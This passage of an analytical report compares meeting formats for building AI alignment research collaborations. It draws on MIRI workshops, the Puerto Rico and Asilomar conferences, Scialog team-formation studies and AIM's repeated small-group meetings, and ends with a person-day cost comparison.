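For senior people, organizers could randomize the date instead. They would list 160 professors they hoped to invite over two years, then choose at random which 80 to invite first. All 160 would still be invited, and the second 80 would serve as a comparison group for the first year. A year is short for a professor to change direction, but long enough to see whether those invited first were more likely to apply for an alignment grant, take on a student in the subject or offer a course.

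## Whether longer or repeated meetings leave more behind

A funder can spend the same money on a few long stays or many short meetings. Advocates of long stays argue that researchers from different fields need days just to understand each other's vocabulary, and months to finish anything. Advocates of short meetings argue that organizers should invite as many people as possible, because nobody can tell in advance who will become interested in alignment, and that most professors won't give up a semester. The choice depends largely on whether researchers lack a chance to meet the right person or the time to work with that person afterwards.

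The long stays at the Simons Institute and in Sydney ended too recently to show whether longer or repeated meetings have more lasting effects. A few of the field's meetings date back about ten years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, began inviting mathematicians to workshops in 2012, and MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists nearly everyone who came. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark helped found, held larger conferences in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar in California.

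| Meeting | Length | People | Immediate product | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's first seven workshops, 2012–14 | 7 to 9 days, except one of three weeks | 4 to 13 | Papers and technical reports in logic | Six guests later joined MIRI's staff |
| Puerto Rico, January 2015 | A long weekend | Several dozen | An open letter and a list of research priorities | A grant program that funded 37 projects |
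| MIRI's six introductory workshops, 2015 | 3 days | 9 to 11 | Posts about projects begun there | Two newcomers later joined MIRI's staff |
| MIRI's colloquium workshops, 2016 | Four meetings of 1 or 2 days | 14 to 20 | Talks and discussion | Unclear, because MIRI listed institutions instead of names |
| Asilomar, January 2017 | A long weekend | Over 100 | 23 principles for AI | A widely cited statement, but no known research group |

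### A system that knows its own probabilities

MIRI's first workshop brought four people together for eight days in November 2012. Their main result concerned a limit that Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s, that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a version of "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it wasn't.

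MIRI cared about this because it wanted to understand AI systems that reason about their own reasoning, for example before rewriting part of themselves. Löb's theorem, a related result, implies that a consistent system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so such a system would have trouble justifying trust in a successor that reasons the same way.

Paul Christiano's idea was to replace truth with probability. The system gives every sentence φ a probability P(φ), and its language includes a symbol for P, so it can also reason about its own probabilities. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) credits a series of workshops with developing the idea further.

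Ideally the system would know its own probabilities exactly, but it can't, for much the same reason as before. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below 50%". There is no value P(G) could have if the system knew that value. If P(G) were below 50% and the system knew it, the system would be certain of G, so P(G) would have to be 100%. If P(G) were 50% or more and the system knew it, the system would be certain that G was false, so P(G) would have to be zero.

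The way out is to let the system know its probabilities as precisely as anyone likes, but never exactly. For any fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

Now P(G) can be 50%. The system gives a probability of 100% to P(G) being between 49% and 51%, and also to it being between 49.99% and 50.01%, but only 50% to it being below 50%. G is the statement that P(G) is below 50%, so the system gives G a probability of 50%, as it should.

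The four participants proved that probabilities with this property can be consistently assigned to every sentence in the language. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The proof relies on a fixed-point theorem, so it shows that the probabilities exist but not how to compute them. The result is neat as logic, but its value for alignment is more doubtful, because people predict their own behavior fairly well without having solved Tarski's problem, and an AI system might too.

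### Which mathematicians stayed

MIRI designed the second workshop, in April 2013, both to recruit people and to get work done. MIRI (2013) planned for eight newcomers to join the original four for nine days, after which the four would carry on alone for another thirteen. Four of the newcomers, Andrew Critch, Benya Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor, later joined MIRI's staff. Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, became a professor at Berkeley and works on AI safety. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey were already studying AI risk at Oxford. Only Qiaochu Yuan, a Berkeley mathematics student who came to two more workshops, has no obvious later career in the field.

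The sixth workshop, in December 2013, lasted a week and was productive at the time. According to *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, earlier results had been slow to appear even as drafts, so participants wrote up the new ones during the workshop and in the days just after. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists them. One report, by Jeremy Hahn, then at Harvard, was on how a reasoner might learn mathematical generalizations from examples. John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside, blogged about the meeting.

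Neither Hahn nor Baez appears on a later list. Hahn made a career in algebraic topology, and Will Sawin, who came in July and again in December, became a well-known number theorist. Of the six newcomers in December, only Nate Soares clearly moved into alignment. He was at Google at the time and later ran MIRI.

The April newcomers had nine days and the December ones seven, so length can hardly explain the difference. But the guests' situations differed. Most of those in April were students or already worked on the subject, while Baez had an established research program to go back to. Writing a technical report in a week evidently didn't ensure that a participant would work on the subject again.

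People who came to more than one of MIRI's first seven workshops were more likely to join its staff later, but the repeat visits may not be the reason. Excluding MIRI's cofounder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, 34 people attended these workshops. Four of the 14 who came more than once later joined the staff (29%), compared with two of the 20 who came once (10%). MIRI presumably invited back the people who seemed keenest, which would produce the same pattern even if a second visit changed nobody's mind.

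Some of the best-known people in the field also came once. They were Steinhardt, Andreas Stuhlmüller, Jan Leike, who was then a student in Freiburg, and Jacob Hilton, who was then at Oxford. Leike and Hilton did each return for a weekend in 2015. Six of the ten alignment researchers who spoke at the first Alignment Workshop in San Francisco had attended a MIRI workshop between 2012 and 2017. They were Steinhardt, Leike, Stuhlmüller, Christiano, Ethan Perez and, assuming he is the "Daniel Hendrycks" on the list, Dan Hendrycks. Most of the six later worked on machine learning rather than on the logic that MIRI had invited people to discuss, though they seem to have kept working on the same problem.

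Tracing collaborations to these workshops is harder. Christiano and Hilton worked together at the Alignment Research Center, but no MIRI list includes them both, so they probably met elsewhere. Christiano attended three workshops with Nisan Stiennon, a Stanford mathematician. In 2020 the two co-wrote, with others, an influential OpenAI paper on training a language model to write summaries that people prefer. They worked at the same company by then, so the workshops may have mattered only by helping Christiano know whom to work with.

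Ramana Kumar of Cambridge is a clearer case. He attended workshops in Oxford in November 2013 and Berkeley in April 2016. Comments on a MIRI paper published by Open Philanthropy credit a "Ramana", evidently Kumar, with its work on theorem provers, programs that construct or check proofs. His own tools were useful to an alignment group, and he stayed in touch for more than two years.

### Weekends and colloquia

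MIRI changed to three-day introductory workshops in 2015. Staff presented open problems, and guests began projects on them. Of the 35 first-time attendees, nine appear on a later list. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematics student at the University of California, Los Angeles, came to the first weekend in May and was on MIRI's staff by August 2016. That September he was lead author of a paper on logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that haven't yet been proved or refuted. This problem had been a main topic in December 2013, and all four of his coauthors had attended MIRI workshops.

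Three days were therefore enough to start someone in alignment work, at least when an employer was waiting to hire. Other effects took much longer to appear. The physicist Jess Riedel came to one weekend in June 2015 and is apparently the same Riedel who announced the Alignment Journal in 2026. One weekend is not a sensible explanation for a journal founded eleven years later, but an organizer who checked after two years would have recorded only that Riedel attended once.

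In 2016 MIRI tried to reach beyond its own approach with the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI. Its four workshops covered transparency, robustness, specifying preferences, and how agents model themselves and one another. MIRI reports attendance of 20, 14, 20 and 20, with participants from Google, IBM and universities including Oxford, Stanford and Montreal. These figures add up to 74, but some people probably attended more than one workshop, so the number of different attendees is unknown.

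### Puerto Rico and the money that followed

The Puerto Rico conference brought AI researchers from universities and companies together with economists, lawyers and ethicists. It led to an open letter, signed by thousands of people, calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the accompanying list of research priorities. Within days Elon Musk promised $10 million for such research. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced about $7 million for 37 projects.

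The conference shouldn't get credit for all 37 grants, because anyone could apply, including researchers who hadn't gone to Puerto Rico. For them, the conference mattered only because it helped attract the money. Percy Liang and Vincent Conitzer both received grants in that round, and both spoke in San Francisco eight years later. The grants let them both work on AI safety from their existing university posts, which a long weekend could not have done.

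The conference deserves some credit for the grants. Musk was already worried about AI, but a donor also needs work to fund and academics willing to do it, and the letter was evidence of both. There is weaker evidence that the conference influenced Russell. He founded a center for alignment research at Berkeley in 2016, mainly with Open Philanthropy's money, but he had already been warning publicly about advanced AI since at least 2014.

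The Asilomar meeting is roughly comparable to the Puerto Rico one, since it was about the same length, had the same organizer and drew a similar crowd. It produced principles that at least 90% of the guests supported, but a principle like "AI should benefit everyone" provides neither funding for students nor a research problem for professors. The institute ran another round of grants in 2018, much smaller than the first. If Puerto Rico led to more research, the first round of grants is the most obvious reason.

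### Small groups and short conversations

Scialog, a series of three-day conferences run by an American research funder, is useful for studying what happens during a meeting. About 50 early-career scientists attend each one, along with senior facilitators. The organizers assign everyone to discussion groups of around ten and to small groups of three or four. At the end, participants form teams of two to four and submit proposals, and the funder supports a minority of them.

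In *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021), Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues studied four of these conferences, with 254 participants and 4,897 pairs who could have teamed up. They divided the time two people spent in a group by the group's size, because each person gets more time in a smaller conversation. By this measure, pairs who submitted a proposal together had spent 63% more time together than pairs who didn't. The difference equaled just 15 extra minutes in a group of four.

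That alone could reflect the organizers' skill at putting compatible people in the same room. For one conference, though, Zajdela and colleagues reconstructed 2,500 other schedules that the assignment program had rated about as highly as the real one. If conversations made no difference, the eventual collaborators should have had about as much time together under those schedules. The real schedule gave them more time together than over 99% of the alternatives did.

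They then compared pairs of strangers. Pairs who had shared a small group had about a 13% chance of teaming up (odds of 0.15), compared with under 2% (odds of 0.017) for pairs who could have shared one under another schedule but didn't. This is close to a natural experiment, and the effect is far larger than that of the evening event at Harvard Medical School. Scialog participants had three days together, very small groups and a deadline before they went home.

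In *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, Zajdela and Landry (2026) found that only 52 of about 114,000 possible trios formed teams. Half an hour together in a group of just those three people was associated with 22 times higher odds of forming a team, compared with 2.4 times higher odds for the same amount of contact between only two of them. These figures are not causal evidence, as Zajdela and Landry say, but they suggest that an organizer who wants a theorist, an alignment researcher and an engineer to work together should put all three at one table.

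People may not need to travel to form teams. A later study covered five virtual and four in-person Scialogs, with 573 participants. RCSA (2025), the funder, reports that assigned groups had a similar effect on team formation in both settings, but that virtual conferences were only about half as good at building community. According to Northwestern University's *Study Reveals Why In-Person Conferences Still Matter in a Virtual World* (2025), people at in-person conferences got to know a larger share of the other attendees.

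This evidence is about how teams start. The two studies of team formation used only the first conference in each series, so they can't show whether a second or third conference adds anything. They also measured joint proposals, but the follow-up at Harvard found that shared rooms had no average effect on later papers.

### When the same people come back

Ecologists have tried a longer format at synthesis centers, where working groups of up to about 20 scientists meet for several days at a time to combine existing data and ideas. Hampton and Parker (2011), in *Collaboration and Productivity in Scientific Synthesis*, drew on ten years of research at the oldest of these centers, in California. They found that groups that spent more time face to face published more papers, as did groups that included a scientist who lived at the center.

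These are correlations, and causation could run the other way, since a group that is making progress has more reason to meet again. Still, the finding about residents suggests that at a theory institute, one person who stays for months could keep a project going for colleagues who come for a few days, at a fraction of the cost of hosting everyone for that long.

In *Maintaining momentum for collaborative working groups in a post-pandemic world*, the directors of eight centers conclude that virtual meetings can't replace in-person working groups. They had supported 68 virtual groups in a year and found that participants tired after a few hours. The directors have an interest in keeping their centers in use, but their claim is compatible with the Scialog results, since half an hour online may be enough to find a collaborator but not to work through a hard problem, which takes days.

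Results also vary widely between groups. At the National Institute for Mathematical and Biological Synthesis, more than 50 working groups published over 300 papers in about a decade, and around half the groups wrote the vast majority of them. A funder who supports only two or three groups could easily pick ones that produce very little.

The American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) built its SQuaREs program around repeated meetings. According to AIM's *SQuaREs*, four to six mathematicians spend a week together on one ambitious problem and can return for up to three weeks over three consecutive years. In one year covered by AIM's *2011 Annual Report on the Second ARCC Grant* (2011), 14 groups with 68 participants came. Seven groups were on their first visit, six on their second and one on its third.

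The four senior members of a new group on geometry and string theory came from different specialties and had "no common language", a problem that bridging workshops also face. They spent the first few days learning to understand one another, which would have used up a two-day workshop. By the end of the week they had worked out what was missing from a proof and had an idea of how to supply it, but they had run out of time to prove the whole conjecture.

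The group on its third visit was working on the Kadison–Singer problem, a 1959 question that arose from quantum mechanics. AIM asked its organizer, Pete Casazza, whether a third meeting was worthwhile. He replied that his only criterion had been to solve the problem, and they hadn't. But he thought the third meeting had gone best, probably because of the two before it, and he expected the group to eventually find a counterexample.

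Three years later Adam Marcus, Daniel Spielman and Nikhil Srivastava, who weren't in the group, used quite different methods to prove that there isn't one. Meeting repeatedly had helped Casazza's group go deeper, and its partial results may well have been worth the effort, but it also gave four people more time to pursue a direction that turned out to be wrong. That is a serious risk in a young field like alignment, where nobody is sure which approach will work.

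Other groups did better. One on number theory met three times between 2017 and 2019 and published papers in two of the most prestigious mathematics journals, according to NSF Math Institutes' *Research Highlights*. Another collaboration used mathematical models of the eye to study the body's blood vessels. According to its members' account in American Institute of Mathematics' *The View from AIM* (2026), it began as a small group in 2014, held a workshop in 2018, met again as a small group, and held another workshop in 2025. Lorenzo Sala first came as a guest in 2018 and was an organizer by 2025. The 2025 workshop included a trauma surgeon and veterinary students, a mix of fields at least as far apart as logic and machine learning.

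AIM chose these examples for a newsletter from a large number of groups. American Institute of Mathematics' *The View from AIM* (2025) reports 148 SQuaREs in about 16 months. AIM also selects its groups from competing proposals, and many of their members have worked together before. Without a comparison with similar groups that AIM turned down, there is no way to tell how much the extra weeks contributed.

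### What each format would have to achieve

A rough calculation shows how much more an expensive format has to achieve. It assumes that everyone's time costs the same per day, that a week has five working days, and that four months contain 17 weeks. It leaves out travel and administration.

- A two-day workshop for 200 people uses 400 person-days.
- A four-month program for 60 people uses 60 × 85 = 5,100 person-days.
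- A group of six that meets for a week in each of three years uses 6 × 15 = 90 person-days.

Nobody knows how often a group of six would turn into a lasting collaboration on alignment, so the table uses several assumed rates. The last two columns give the number of lasting collaborations each larger meeting would need to produce to have the same cost per collaboration.

| Share of small groups that last | Person-days per collaboration | Needed from the two-day workshop | Needed from the four-month program |
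|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 4.4 | 57 |
| Half | 180 | 2.2 | 28 |
| A quarter | 360 | 1.1 | 14 |
| A tenth | 900 | 0.4 | 5.7 |

If a workshop of 200 reliably led to two lasting collaborations, small groups would have to succeed at least 45% of the time to be more efficient. Adding a day of travel for each trip raises the workshop's figure in the first row to 5.6 and lowers the program's to 48, because people at a long program travel only once.

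The calculation counts all of the visitors' time at the institute, but they spend most of it on research they would have done at home. If only a fifth of their time is counted, the long program uses 1,020 person-days and needs 11 lasting collaborations in the first row, or about six in the second. Either number would be demanding for 60 people, but no longer unrealistic.

This comparison favors the small groups too much, because someone first has to find six people who want to work together. If half of the successful groups would have formed anyway, each collaboration the program adds costs twice as much. The small groups also can't introduce 200 people to the subject, which may be worth doing even if no collaboration follows.

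Comparing the two short formats by cost gives a similar ranking. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, AIM was awarded $6 million for 2020 to 2025 and expected about 750 mathematicians a year. That is $1,600 per person per week, or about $29,000 for six people to meet for a week in each of three years, although AIM also has other funding. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,100 per person for the New Orleans Alignment Workshop, which would come to $220,000 for 200 guests, nearly eight times as much.

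MIRI's first seven alignment workshops took about 570 person-days, counting weekends and Yudkowsky's time, compared with 400 for a two-day meeting of 200 people. Six of the guests went on to work at MIRI, several of them together for years. MIRI had the unusual advantage of being a small organization looking for staff, and a university group without jobs to offer shouldn't expect the same result.

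Organizers can combine formats. AIM runs week-long workshops for 25 to 30 people, and some participants later apply to return as a small group. An alignment organizer could hold one two-day workshop for 200 guests and then invite them to propose groups of six. If ten groups met for five days a year for three years, the plan would take 1,300 person-days, about a quarter as many as the four-month program.
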